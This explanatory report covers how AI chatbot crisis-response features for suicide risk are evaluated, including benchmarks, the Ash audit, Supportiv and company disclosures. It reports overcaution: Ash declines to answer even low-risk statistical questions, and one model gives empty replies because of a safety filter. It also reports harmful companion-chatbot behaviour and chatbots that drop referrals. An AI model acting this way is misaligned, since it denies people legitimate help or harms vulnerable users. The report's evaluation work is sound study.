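# Measuring whether AI crisis-response features help people in real use

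## Crisis-response features and the ways of judging them

A crisis-response feature is any part of a software product that detects possible suicide or self-harm risk and responds with a referral, a banner, an alert or human review. Search engines have shown crisis-line numbers for more than a decade. AI chatbots have since adopted the practice, but people use them differently, returning for weeks or months and confiding in them before, during and after a crisis. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) reports that up to one in eight American adolescents turn to chatbots for mental health support. Some of these users disclose suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan or intent), and others disclose non-suicidal self-injury (deliberate harm to one's own body without intent to die).

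Most published tests of crisis-response features check whether the feature switches on when it should, which is fairly easy for a company to do. Finding out whether the feature helps anyone requires post-deployment evaluation, which means studying it among its actual users after release.

### The main features

The most common feature is the referral, a message that points the user to a crisis line, an emergency service or another source of human help. In the United States, the usual destination is 988, the national Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. The chatbot often includes the referral in its reply, and companies differ in what else the chatbot does. Saltz and Leibowicz compared the public policies of six companies as of February 2026 for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings AI companies together with researchers and civil society groups. Google's policy was for Gemini to redirect users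 at high risk to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. OpenAI's ChatGPT gave the referral and continued the conversation, expressing empathy and offering "grounding" exercises that turn a person's attention to their surroundings. Saltz and Leibowicz found no public policy on the subject from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

A banner is a panel that the app displays alongside the conversation. In Anthropic's Claude, a classifier (a separate program that sorts messages into categories) triggers the banner, so its appearance does not depend on the wording of the chatbot's reply. Because the banner exists only in the app, someone who uses the same model through another company's product may never see one.

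An alert goes to someone the user chose in advance, such as a friend or parent. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact works this way. With an alert, the user doesn't have to make the first call but loses some privacy.

In human review, the system passes a worrying conversation to the company's staff. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that then contacted the police over self-harm or connected the user directly to a human helper. Clinicians call such a direct connection a warm handoff, and research on adolescents with depression and anxiety has found it more effective than an electronic referral. Showing a crisis-line number on a screen is much weaker than a warm handoff. It also differs from a safety plan, which is a written list of warning signs, coping strategies and contacts that a clinician and patient draw up together.

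### The steps from disclosure to safety

For any of these features to protect someone, six things have to happen in order:

1. The user discloses risk, openly or in hints.
2. The system detects it.
3. The product shows help that suits the person's situation and country.
4. The user acts, by calling, texting or talking to someone.
5. The service answers.
6. The person is safer afterwards than they would otherwise have been.

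An older model in psychiatry, the Goldberg-Huxley pathway to care, has the same structure. A person moves from distress to treatment through a series of filters (recognition, disclosure, referral, access), and some people drop out at each. If each of the six steps succeeded for a hypothetical 80% of the people who reached it, the whole sequence would succeed for 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Near-perfect performance at one step is therefore weak evidence that the whole sequence works.

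The fourth step seems especially likely to fail. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which only a minority of people who saw crisis-line information while searching online about suicide went on to call. Programmes to encourage help-seeking have improved people's attitudes to it but, on average, have not changed what they do. Psychologists use the term help negation for people's tendency to become less willing to seek help as their symptoms get worse. Some hold back because they fear that a call will bring police to their door or lead to an involuntary stay in hospital.

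The sixth step compares what happened to users with what would have happened without the feature. Some users would have called a crisis line without any prompt, and some would have stayed safe that night on their own, so a count of callers who are well a month later overstates the feature's effect. Companies and researchers often measure a proxy outcome instead, which is something easy to count that stands in for the result that matters. One example is a click on a phone number. Clicks belong to the fourth step, so how well they measure the sixth depends on everything that happens between the two.

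### RE-AIM and fidelity

Implementation science is the study of how proven practices fare in ordinary use. It arose because programmes that did well in trials, with selected participants and motivated staff, repeatedly did much less in ordinary clinics or never reached them. One of its most widely used frameworks is RE-AIM, short for reach, effectiveness, adoption, implementation and maintenance. The editorial *Use of the RE-AIM Framework* traces it to a 1999 article by Glasgow, Vogt and colleagues in the *American Journal of Public Health*, and *Understanding and applying the RE-AIM framework* counts more than 700 publications that have used it explicitly. The questions in the table follow the definitions in *Test@work*, an evaluation of HIV testing for construction workers. The measures in the last column adapt the framework to chatbots.

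| Dimension | Question | Possible measure for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Who takes part, and do they resemble the people the programme is for? | Share of users at risk who see the referral, banner or alert option, by age, language and openness of disclosure |
| Effectiveness | What changes for individuals, for better or worse, and does it differ between groups? | Difference in contact with human help, suicidal ideation or attempts between users with the feature and similar users without it |
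| Adoption | Which organisations take the programme up, and what stops the others? | Share of apps built on a model whose developers switch the feature on |
| Implementation | How consistently do people deliver it, and at what cost? | Share of detected cases in which the right help appeared promptly; hours of reviewers' time |
| Maintenance | Does it last? | The same figures a year later and after each new model release |

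The denominator of reach is everyone at risk, including people the system missed, so a company cannot calculate reach from only the conversations its classifier flagged. Someone also has to read a sample of the unflagged conversations. Reach differs from uptake, which is the share of people offered a feature or referral who use it. A banner that appears to every user at risk but is tapped by hardly anyone has high reach and low uptake.

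Adoption matters even for a feature that one company builds into its own app, because other companies build products on the same models. Meta, for instance, supplies developers with a safety model that recognises suicide and self-harm content, and each developer decides whether to use it to block replies or show banners.

The central idea in implementation is fidelity, the degree to which a programme is delivered as designed. Suppose a trial of a new banner finds no benefit. This casts doubt on the idea behind the banner if it appeared in 95% of the conversations it was meant for, but the trial has tested very little if a software fault kept the banner off half of all phones. Without a record of fidelity, nobody can tell which of these happened.

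Few studies of suicide prevention measure fidelity or final outcomes, even in hospitals and clinics. Chen, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation strategies in suicide prevention*, reviewed 32 studies published between 2013 and 2022 that had used at least one implementation strategy, such as staff training or regular feedback on performance. Seventeen measured whether staff identified risk, for example through screening rates, and 15 measured follow-up care such as referrals and appointments. Only seven measured suicidal behaviour, meaning attempts or deaths, and three reported fidelity to any of their implementation strategies. Chen and colleagues also planned to examine which strategies work best, but dropped the question because too few studies were eligible and those studies reported too little detail.

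This is partly excusable because attempts and deaths are so rare, even among people at high risk, that a study needs a very large number of participants to detect a change in them. Still, the field whose methods chatbot companies might borrow has mostly measured intermediate outcomes.

### Terms for trials and detectors

The standard way to establish effectiveness is a randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to the programme or to a comparison group. The comparison group often gets usual care, the service people would have received without the programme. The groups should differ at the outset only by chance, so a later difference larger than chance would produce is evidence that the programme caused it.

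Intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone assigned to each group, whether or not they used what was offered. If 10,000 users are assigned to see a new banner and 400 tap it, those 400 were probably more ready to seek help than the rest. Comparing them with those who didn't tap it would therefore attribute to the banner a difference that already existed. Comparing all 10,000 with everyone in the other group avoids this problem, but makes the measured effect smaller when few people use the banner.

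A detector's sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true. When true cases are rare, a detector can have a high sensitivity and a low positive predictive value. For example, if 1,000 out of a million conversations involve real risk, a detector that flags 90% of those and 1% of the others will flag 900 true cases and 9,990 false ones, so its positive predictive value is about 8%. That many false alarms may be tolerable if the detector triggers a banner, but probably not if it sends an alert to someone's mother.

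### What scripted tests measure

Nearly all the published evidence on how chatbots respond to users in a suicidal crisis comes from simulation. Researchers write the user's messages, or have another AI model play the user, and then score the replies. This method exposes nobody in crisis to an experiment. It also lets researchers send the same messages to many chatbots, so that differences in the replies come from the chatbots. Simulation tests the detection and display-of-help steps of the chain.

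In September 2026 Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 such conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each began with one of 15 openers that clinicians had adapted from the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard clinical instrument. The openers ranged from a passive wish to be dead to a stated intent to act. When the chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user declined, kept declining up to ten times if the chatbot kept recommending it, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

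The chatbots gave a referral in their first reply in 99.7% of conversations, and almost all of those referrals named a specific resource. After the first refusal, the chatbots differed widely in persistence, which the researchers measured as the number of refusals a chatbot answered by recommending outside help again. Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 9.94 out of ten, and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.01. Eight chatbots dropped the referral after a single refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five cases where the researchers could compare successive versions of a chatbot, the newer version persisted less.

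Persistence is not a measure of quality. Gemini 3.7 Flash hardly ever stopped repeating the referral, but it asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject. The four Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing. Of the 8,818 replies across all the chatbots that urged outside help after a refusal, 2.0% asked what was keeping the user from seeking it, a basic step taught to lay people who refer others to suicide care. Nepal and colleagues say that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. Their study does establish that a test limited to the first reply would have rated 17 very different products as practically identical.

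A second study from October 2026, *DistressBench* (2026), appears to contradict the 99.7%. Rein, Oathout and colleagues at Scale AI tested 25 models on 718 conversations in which clinicians and crisis counsellors had written the user messages. They report that in 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it failed to route the user toward human help. The *Time* article *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) carried the summary that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources". Because of how the benchmark is scored, the 35.3% does not mean that a third of users in crisis got no referral.

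Each DistressBench conversation has its own checklist, with an average of between nine and ten items, each weighted by its importance in that situation. A panel of three AI models judges whether the reply satisfies each item, and the score is the weight of the satisfied items divided by the total weight. Some items concern recognising the crisis and others resources. The 35.3% is the share of fully recognised conversations (12,824 of 36,337) in which the final reply missed at least one resources item. A reply that gave the 988 number but left out a safety step the clinician had asked for could count as a failure.

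Rein and colleagues re-examined a random sample of 200 of these failures. In 94.5%, the model had offered some route to human help during the conversation, and in 77.0% it had named a crisis line or emergency service. In 18%, the final reply contained no route to human help, often because the model had given one earlier and did not repeat it. Given the overall failure rate, this implies that roughly 2% of the fully recognised conversations offered no route anywhere and about 6% offered none in the last reply. These estimates are rough because the sample is small, and they exclude the conversations, around a third of the total, in which the model missed at least one recognition item.

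The rest of the gap from 99.7% probably comes from differences in the test material. Nepal and colleagues opened with statements about wanting to die and accepted any recommendation to contact another person. DistressBench covers 23 kinds of presentation, including psychosis, eating disorders and masked distress. More than half of its conversations run for several turns, and only the last reply is scored. The two studies are therefore compatible. Current models almost always offer a referral when someone says they are suicidal, but what they offer is often generic or incomplete by a clinician's standard.

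The company mpathic also found that models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than more ambiguous cases, using 300 role plays designed by 50 licensed clinicians, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) likewise found that models handled indirect or ambiguous signals of risk poorly. In DistressBench, Claude Fable 5 returned an empty reply in up to 7.5% of attempts, and a test that counts any refusal as safe would have passed all of these replies. Rein and colleagues attribute them to a safety filter, which fired in 34.2% of attempts at conversations with an escalating pattern and in 0.8% of those about planning a suicide.

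### Whether the scoring can be trusted

All of these studies use an AI model for most of the judging because clinicians cannot read tens of thousands of replies. The most careful published check of such a judge was done for VERA-MH, an open-source test from Spring Health, a mental health company. As Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe in *VERA-MH*, one model plays a user, taking on one of 100 personas who differ in risk and openness, and a second model answers up to 35 short questions about the conversation. The answers determine the chatbot's rating on five dimensions: whether it detects potential risk, confirms the risk by asking, guides the user to human care, converses supportively, and stays within the limits of an AI.

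In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) compared that judge with clinicians. They generated 90 conversations using three chatbots and an earlier set of ten personas. Three clinicians from a pool of six independently rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot had produced it. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the AI judge and the clinicians' majority view. Both values exceed the 0.70 threshold the researchers used for reliability.

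This is good evidence that the AI judge applies the rubric much as a clinician would. However, all six raters worked for Spring Health and had trained on the rubric together, so outside clinicians might agree less. More importantly, agreement about whether a reply follows a rubric does not show whether following the rubric helps anyone. DistressBench gives some reason for worry, because its clinicians agreed reasonably well on whether a reply satisfied a given checklist item, but barely more than chance when they rated whole replies, including whether they would send them. Rein and colleagues therefore advise against treating the score as a measure of care delivered. Reply length also makes the score harder to interpret, since the top model wrote replies more than twice as long as the typical model's and fell from first place to seventh after a statistical adjustment for length.

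### Whether the test matches the product

Many scripted tests query the model through an API, the programming interface that developers use, rather than through the public app. VERA-MH by design scores only the model's text, not pop-ups or escalation to human staff, so it cannot assess three of the four features described above. Nepal and colleagues also used APIs, without the hidden instructions and safety layers that a consumer app may add.

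Studies disagree about how much it matters whether a chatbot is tested through its API or its consumer app. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 30 questions about suicide to five chatbots, 100 times each by both routes. For the questions that clinicians had rated as very high risk, the chatbots answered directly 24.8% of the time through the API and 4.6% through the app. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants, and found that apart from resource banners the apps were not generally safer than the APIs. Cantor and colleagues scored single answers to risky questions, while Transluce scored 14 behaviours over whole conversations. Transluce also tested models released as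 late as July. Either difference could explain the disagreement, but until it is resolved, an API result is weak evidence about an app.

Companion apps, which present the chatbot as a friend or partner, have to be tested through the product itself. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) held 960 simulated 20-turn conversations through public interfaces. Replika and three Character.AI characters averaged 15.1 instances of harmful behaviour per conversation, compared with 5.0 for general-purpose chatbots. One of the three characters was designed to be a bully, which may have raised the companion average.

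Even with better access to the apps, tests with simulated users could not measure the later steps of the chain. A simulated user cannot call a crisis line, and the one in the study by Nepal and colleagues refused help because the script required it. The method cannot measure whether people take up the help offered, how the crisis line responds, or whether they are safe afterwards. Even the detection results apply to real users only to the extent that the simulated users resemble them, and clinicians in the study by Bentley and colleagues gave its simulated users mixed ratings for realism. Checking whether the results hold for real users requires conversations with real people, such as the 20,000 exchanges examined in an audit of a chatbot called Ash.

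## An audit of 20,000 real conversations with the Ash chatbot

Slingshot AI built Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. In early 2026 the company published an audit of 20,000 conversations between Ash and its users. Like the scripted tests, the audit covers only whether Ash detects a crisis and displays help, but it uses messages from real users.

### Ash's two safeguards

The first safeguard is the conversational model, which writes Ash's replies. Slingshot trained it on psychotherapy data with identifying details removed, then on expert-annotated examples. When a user seems to be at risk, the model is supposed to include a referral in its reply, such as the 988 number or a local equivalent.

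The second safeguard is a two-stage classifier that reads the user's messages without access to the conversational model's assessment of them. A fast program first converts each message into numbers that represent its meaning and flags anything that might indicate risk. Slingshot tuned this stage for high sensitivity (recall), so it raises many false alarms. A slower language model then rereads the flagged messages and discards those it judges harmless. If it confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and puts Ash under closer monitoring for up to five turns.

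Separating the conversational model from the crisis banner has a clinical purpose. Someone who mentions a suicide attempt from ten years ago may benefit more from an ordinary conversation about it than from a crisis script. The model can continue that conversation while the banner shows a crisis line number. The separation also gives the product two chances to detect each case.

### How the audit worked

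If each transcript took five minutes to read, clinicians would need more than 1,600 hours to read all 20,000, and they would spend nearly all of that time on conversations without any risk. Slingshot therefore used a second detector to choose which conversations the clinicians would read.

The researchers randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December 2025, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. They included only conversations with at least three messages, which excludes any in which a user disclosed suicidal ideation in one message, got one reply and left, whether to call a crisis line or because the reply put them off.

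An AI judge, which Slingshot had calibrated against licensed psychologists' ratings, then assessed every conversation four times. It received the whole session and background from the user's earlier sessions, and determined whether the user showed signs of suicidal ideation or non-suicidal self-injury. Repeating the assessment helps because a language model can give different answers to the same borderline case.

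Two psychologists read each session that the judge flagged but the classifier had not, and a third settled any disagreement. They decided whether the risk was real and, if so, whether the conversational model had provided crisis resources anyway. A session counted as a failure if the risk was real and the user got neither the banner nor a referral from the model.

In the September batch, a session went to the psychologists if it received at least one flag out of a possible four. This produced more false alarms than the psychologists could keep up with, so the researchers required three flags for December. December sessions with one or two flags got no clinical review, so any failures in them would be missing from the results. The September reviews give some idea of what such sessions contain, but the combined failure rate still mixes a broader search in September with a narrower one in December.

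### Three failures, and out of how many

The audit found three conversations in which Ash failed to provide crisis resources. All three involved non-suicidal self-injury, and none involved suicide risk. Slingshot reports the failure rate as 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 conversations the judge flagged.

The psychiatrist Thomas Insel (2026), in *Chatbot Safety*, gives a breakdown of the 800. The classifier had already detected 456 of them. Of the remaining 344, the clinicians confirmed risk in 80, and in 77 of those the conversational model had given an appropriate crisis response. The other 264 were false alarms by the judge. Ash could not have failed in those conversations by the audit's definition, yet they count in the denominator. The rate depends heavily on which conversations one divides by:

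| Denominator | Number | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations in the audit | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 800 | 0.38% |
| Flagged conversations, without the 264 false alarms | 536 | 0.56% |
| Cases that clinicians confirmed after the classifier had missed them | 80 | 3.75% |

Slingshot's stated aim was to measure failures as a share of the cases that clinicians confirmed. In the main review, that share was 3 out of 80, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 11%. This is the conversational model's failure rate when the classifier has already missed the case. For the product as a whole, 3 out of 536 is a better estimate, provided that the 456 conversations the classifier detected were all real cases and that the banner appeared in each. Because the clinicians read only what the classifier had missed, they could not check either condition or measure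 how often the banner appeared to people who were not at risk.

The breakdown supports having two safeguards. Among the flagged conversations, the classifier caught at most 456 of 536 real cases, or 85%. A banner alone would have shown nothing to users in the other 80, but the conversational model covered all but three of them.

### The rule of three

The steps described so far can find a failure only in a conversation that the judge flagged. To look for failures that both the judge and the classifier had missed, the researchers also gave 600 randomly chosen conversations from the 20,000 to clinicians, who did not know what either detector had decided. The clinicians found risk in six conversations. The judge had flagged all six, and the conversational model had provided crisis resources in each. The judge had also flagged five conversations that the clinicians considered free of risk.

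The true failure rate can be above zero even when a sample contains no failures. If each case fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, because a higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* for large *n*, since ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

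Slingshot applied the rule to all 600 conversations and got an upper bound of 3/600, or 0.5%. This correctly bounds the failure rate across all conversations, but 594 of the 600 contained no risk for Ash to miss. Because only about 1% of the conversations involved risk, Ash could fail in half of those and still have an overall failure rate of 0.5%. In a set of 20,000 conversations, that rate would amount to 100 failures.

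The random sample included only six cases of someone at risk, too few to estimate precisely how often Ash fails such users. An exact calculation, which so small a number requires, gives an upper bound of 39% on the failure rate. The sample therefore can't distinguish a product that fails one in five users at risk from one that fails one in a thousand. The estimate of the judge's sensitivity is similarly imprecise. It was 100% in this sample, but the 95% confidence interval starts at 54%.

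Clinicians would have to read far more conversations to get a useful upper bound on the failure rate. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 cases of real risk with no failures, and at the rate found in this sample, they would have to read about 30,000 random conversations to find that many. The cases would also have to be independent. Slingshot sampled conversations rather than people, so several failures could come from one user whose way of talking the detectors miss.

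The sample also suggests that the larger audit may have overcounted. Six cases in 600 implies about 200 in the full 20,000, with an upper 95% confidence limit of roughly 435, but the audit counted 536. Some of the 456 conversations that the classifier detected were therefore probably false alarms. If so, the classifier caught less than 85% of the real cases among those the judge had flagged.

### What two detectors can miss together

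A second detector is most useful when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If two detectors each miss 10% of cases, both will miss the same case only 1% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but could do so nearly 10% of the time if they fail on the same indirect phrases. Ash's classifier and the AI judge both rely on language models reading the same text, so their mistakes probably overlap. The judge has the advantage of seeing the whole session and the user's history, but its instructions describe false alarms as deeply harmful and at one point state that the detection system did not flag the session. Either statement might make the judge flag less often.

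The classifier, the judge and the clinicians had only the transcript, so none of them could detect suicidal intent that a user concealed from Ash. Insel, who directed the US National Institute of Mental Health from 2002 to 2015, points out that most people who die by suicide deny suicidal intent when asked. He finds the audit reassuring overall but treats its count of failures as a lower bound, because nobody knows whether any of these users harmed themselves after a conversation that the judge had passed.

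The sample may also make Ash look better than it is. Users who agree to share their conversations may trust the product more than others do and speak more openly, which would make their risk easier to detect. Four of the audit's six authors work for Slingshot, and the company helped fund a fifth author's research. Clinicians reviewed the random sample blind, which guarded against bias. But the transcripts are too sensitive to publish, so outsiders can't repeat the work.

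The audit's largest gap is that it doesn't show whether people benefited from the crisis resources they received. Insel writes that there is little data to suggest that showing people a crisis line is effective. The audit would count a clumsy reply as a success if it ended with the 988 number, and a thoughtful conversation about self-injury as a failure if it contained no number. The three failures could include such conversations.

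### Ash's scores on scripted tests

Slingshot also ran Ash and six general-purpose models through four scripted benchmarks. One used prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and substance use. On that benchmark, 6.2% of Ash's replies were potentially harmful, compared with about 17% to 52% for the other models, which included versions of GPT-5, Gemini and DeepSeek that newer releases have since replaced. On the suicide and self-harm prompts alone, the rate was 0.4% for Ash and between 8% and 44% for the others. On the self-harm prompts in a second benchmark, every model scored at least 99.95%, too close to tell them apart.

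The 6.2% and the audit's 0.38% measure different failures, so they don't show that Ash does better in real life than in tests. The benchmark counts harmful content in replies to prompts written to elicit it, while the audit counts missing crisis resources. A conversation could contain both a harmful reply and a crisis number. Slingshot also ran the benchmarks on the conversational model alone, without the classifier or the banner, whereas the audit covered the product as people used it.

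The benchmarks tested how directly Ash answers questions about suicide, which the audit was not designed to measure. On a set of 30 questions, Ash hardly ever gave a direct answer to the most dangerous ones, but it also directly answered only 5% of the lowest-risk ones, most of which asked for statistics. The three GPT models answered all of those directly. When asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, Ash gave a direct answer 25% of the time, compared with 74% to 100% for the other models. When the user reported having such thoughts and asked for advice, Ash answered directly 93% of the time, more than any other model. Slingshot's researchers acknowledge that the low figures could reflect either sensible caution or indiscriminate avoidance. A reply that avoids the question could itself fail someone looking for help.

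### Supportiv: a detector with human moderators

Supportiv, a company that runs anonymous group chats for people with similar troubles, combines an AI detector with human moderators. A trained moderator leads each chat of up to five users. When the detector flags a message, the moderator can ask the user directly whether they want to kill themselves right now. Someone who says yes, or who cannot commit to staying safe, gets a referral. Moderators can also ask without a flag.

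*Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (2026), a study whose authors are all current or former Supportiv employees, analysed 169,181 chats from 2024. It takes the moderators' judgement as the truth and compares the detector with it:

| | Moderator identified risk | Moderator did not |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flagged | 12,602 | 14,735 |
| Detector did not flag | 1,799 | 140,666 |

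The detector's sensitivity was 87.5% and its positive predictive value was 46.1%, so slightly more than half of its flags were false alarms. That seems acceptable when a false alarm takes a moderator's attention and leads to one blunt question to the user. The moderators caught the 1,799 cases in the bottom row, which a system relying on the detector alone would have missed. No human monitors Ash's conversations as they happen, so when its classifier misses a case, the response depends entirely on the conversational model.

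Supportiv's headline figure, 90.3% agreement between the detector and the moderators, is a poor measure because most chats contain no risk. A detector that never flagged anything would have agreed with the moderators 91.5% of the time. The study also reports suicidal ideation in 3.19% of live chats, but that figure is the 14,401 cases divided by 449,946 user visits. Dividing by the number of chats gives about 8.5%.

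The moderators' judgement is also a weaker standard than the blind review in the Ash audit. In 81% of the cases that moderators classed as active suicidal ideation, the detector had flagged the case first, so the moderator could see the flag before deciding. This probably inflates the agreement between them. But the moderators could ask the user questions, whereas Slingshot's clinicians had only a transcript.

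Supportiv also measured speed, which the Ash audit did not. In cases of active ideation, moderators began their assessment an average of 71 seconds after the detector's flag. Crisis resources followed an average of 245 seconds after the last assessment question, partly because moderators and other users often kept talking with the person. This latter delay had a standard deviation of 557 seconds, so some people must have waited much longer than four minutes.

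The study also reports that users felt better by the end of a chat. Among those with passive suicidal ideation (thoughts of death without an intention to act), depression scores fell by 26.3%. An AI model produced these scores from users' messages. Everyone in the comparison was using Supportiv, so the results don't show how people would have fared without it. The researchers also included a chat only if one of the user's first three messages scored at least 5 out of 10 for the emotion being measured. People selected at a low point tend to look better soon afterwards even without help, which is called regression to the mean. Users without suicidal ideation improved by about as much, which is equally consistent with regression to the mean and with a benefit from the service.

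This analysis does not include the 5,472 users with active ideation. The study says they were referred to crisis care, which meant that Supportiv removed them from the chat and sent them to a web page of crisis lines and emergency services. The study has no record of how many contacted any of these services.

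## ChatGPT's reported figures and its Trusted Contact alerts

ChatGPT has far more users than Ash or Supportiv. Its maker, OpenAI, has published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal intent and how well the chatbot replies to them. In May 2026, OpenAI added Trusted Contact, which can alert someone the user has chosen. The company has explained in detail how the alerts work, but when NPR reported on the feature in September, OpenAI gave no figures on how many people use it.

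### The estimate of 0.15% of weekly users

Two months after the parents of a teenager named Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death, the company published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", or about 1.2 million of the roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) puts the number at over 1.35 million by applying the same percentage to 900 million weekly users, the count in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The increase comes entirely from growth in ChatGPT's user count, so it isn't evidence that a larger share of users had become suicidal.

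To make the estimate, OpenAI used a written taxonomy of the signs of suicidal thinking, which outside clinicians reviewed. A detection system then looked for those signs in real conversations. Because these signs are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can change the estimate a great deal. If *p* is the true share of users at risk, *s* the detector's sensitivity and *a* the share of other users it flags by mistake, the total share it flags is *f* = *sp* + *a*(1 − *p*), so *p* = (*f* − *a*)/(*s* − *a*).

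If the detector flagged 0.15% of users, had a sensitivity of 80% and raised no false alarms, the true share would be 0.19%, or 1.5 million of 800 million users. If it had the same sensitivity but wrongly flagged one in every thousand users who were not at risk, the true share would be 0.06%, or about 500,000. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases, and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. But it published neither the detector's sensitivity nor its false-alarm rate, and didn't explain whether it had corrected for them, so the 1.2 million is best treated as a rough indication of scale.

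The estimate counts only explicit signs, so it also leaves out people who hint at suicidal thoughts or hide them. OpenAI separately estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. That figure can't be converted into a number of people, because one person may send a single such message and another may send hundreds. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 wouldn't give a yearly one either, because it would count people who return in later weeks more than once.

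Even a rough count of people at risk helps measure reach. If a company reported showing 100,000 banners a week, a reader would need to know whether 120,000 or 1.2 million people should have seen one.

### Better replies in live traffic and in test cases

OpenAI also estimated that, in conversations about suicide and self-harm, replies that didn't fully comply with its desired behaviour had become 65% less common. This is its only result on the quality of suicide-related replies in live traffic, and OpenAI didn't give the starting rate. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 3.5%, which would leave 35,000 non-compliant replies per million, or from 1% to 0.35%, which would leave 3,500.

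Several things also changed between the two periods being compared. OpenAI updated its default model on 3 October 2025, but it had also expanded access to crisis hotlines and begun sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. The 65% may reflect all of these changes. The desired behaviour also concerns only the reply, such as directing people to a helpline, so a compliant reply counts as a success whether or not the user called.

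The other results come from test cases that OpenAI chose because they were difficult. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) adds results from a narrower test, in which an AI grader checked only whether a reply contained content that company policy prohibits, so a cold or useless reply could pass.

| Conversations | Judge | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live traffic about suicide and self-harm | OpenAI, using its taxonomy | Earlier live traffic | Estimated 65% fewer non-compliant replies |
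| Difficult cases, 630 replies | Clinicians | GPT-4o, an older model | 52% fewer undesired replies |
| More than 1,000 difficult conversations | Automated grader | August version of GPT-5 | 91% compliant, up from 77% |
| Difficult prompts expressing intent to self-harm | AI grader | August version of GPT-5 | 93.3% free of prohibited content, up from 87.4% |
| Difficult prompts seeking self-harm instructions | AI grader | August version of GPT-5 | 89.0% free of prohibited content, up from 80.5% |

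OpenAI's test contained an unusually high proportion of conversations that models handle badly, so the 91% compliance rate doesn't mean that 9% of suicidal users got a bad reply. OpenAI states that its error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic. The live error rate is probably lower, but OpenAI hasn't given it. Non-compliance on the automated test fell from 23% to 9%, a 61% reduction, which is somewhat reassuring because it is close to the 65% reduction in live traffic. However, both results depend on the same taxonomy, so a flaw in OpenAI's idea of a good reply would affect both.

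Clinicians don't fully agree on what a good reply is. Across the mental health, emotional reliance and suicide cases, OpenAI's experts reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time. If half the replies were undesirable, two clinicians guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so the experts' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. The VERA-MH clinicians, who had trained together, agreed more closely.

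In May 2026, OpenAI published further results in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. It had introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier signs of risk that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. A request that looks ordinary by itself may look dangerous if the same person talked about wanting to die the day before. On internal tests that imitated high-risk situations, safe replies in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% within long conversations. Across separate conversations, they improved by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI again left out the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, and an error in one could affect how ChatGPT treats the user in later conversations.

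OpenAI's first report on teenage users, from October 2026, does describe what users did. Nearly half of those shown a reminder to take a break stopped using ChatGPT or ended the chat within five minutes, according to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relayed a Reuters story. OpenAI presented this as a sign that its measures were working, but many of those teenagers might have stopped anyway, and there is no comparison group to show how many. The reminders aren't a crisis-response feature, but OpenAI could count what users do after a crisis referral in the same way.

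### What Anthropic and Google have published

Other companies' disclosures are uneven too. Saltz and Leibowicz found that AI companies were inconsistent in documenting how they judge success.

In December 2025, Anthropic published several sets of test results for Claude in *Protecting the well-being of our users*. In the most informative test, researchers took real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had shared through the app's feedback button, and had newer models continue them from the middle. Older versions of Claude had written the earlier replies and had sometimes handled the conversation badly. A model treats those replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to change course.

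| Model | Appropriate replies to single messages with clear risk | Appropriate handling of simulated longer conversations | Appropriate continuation of real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

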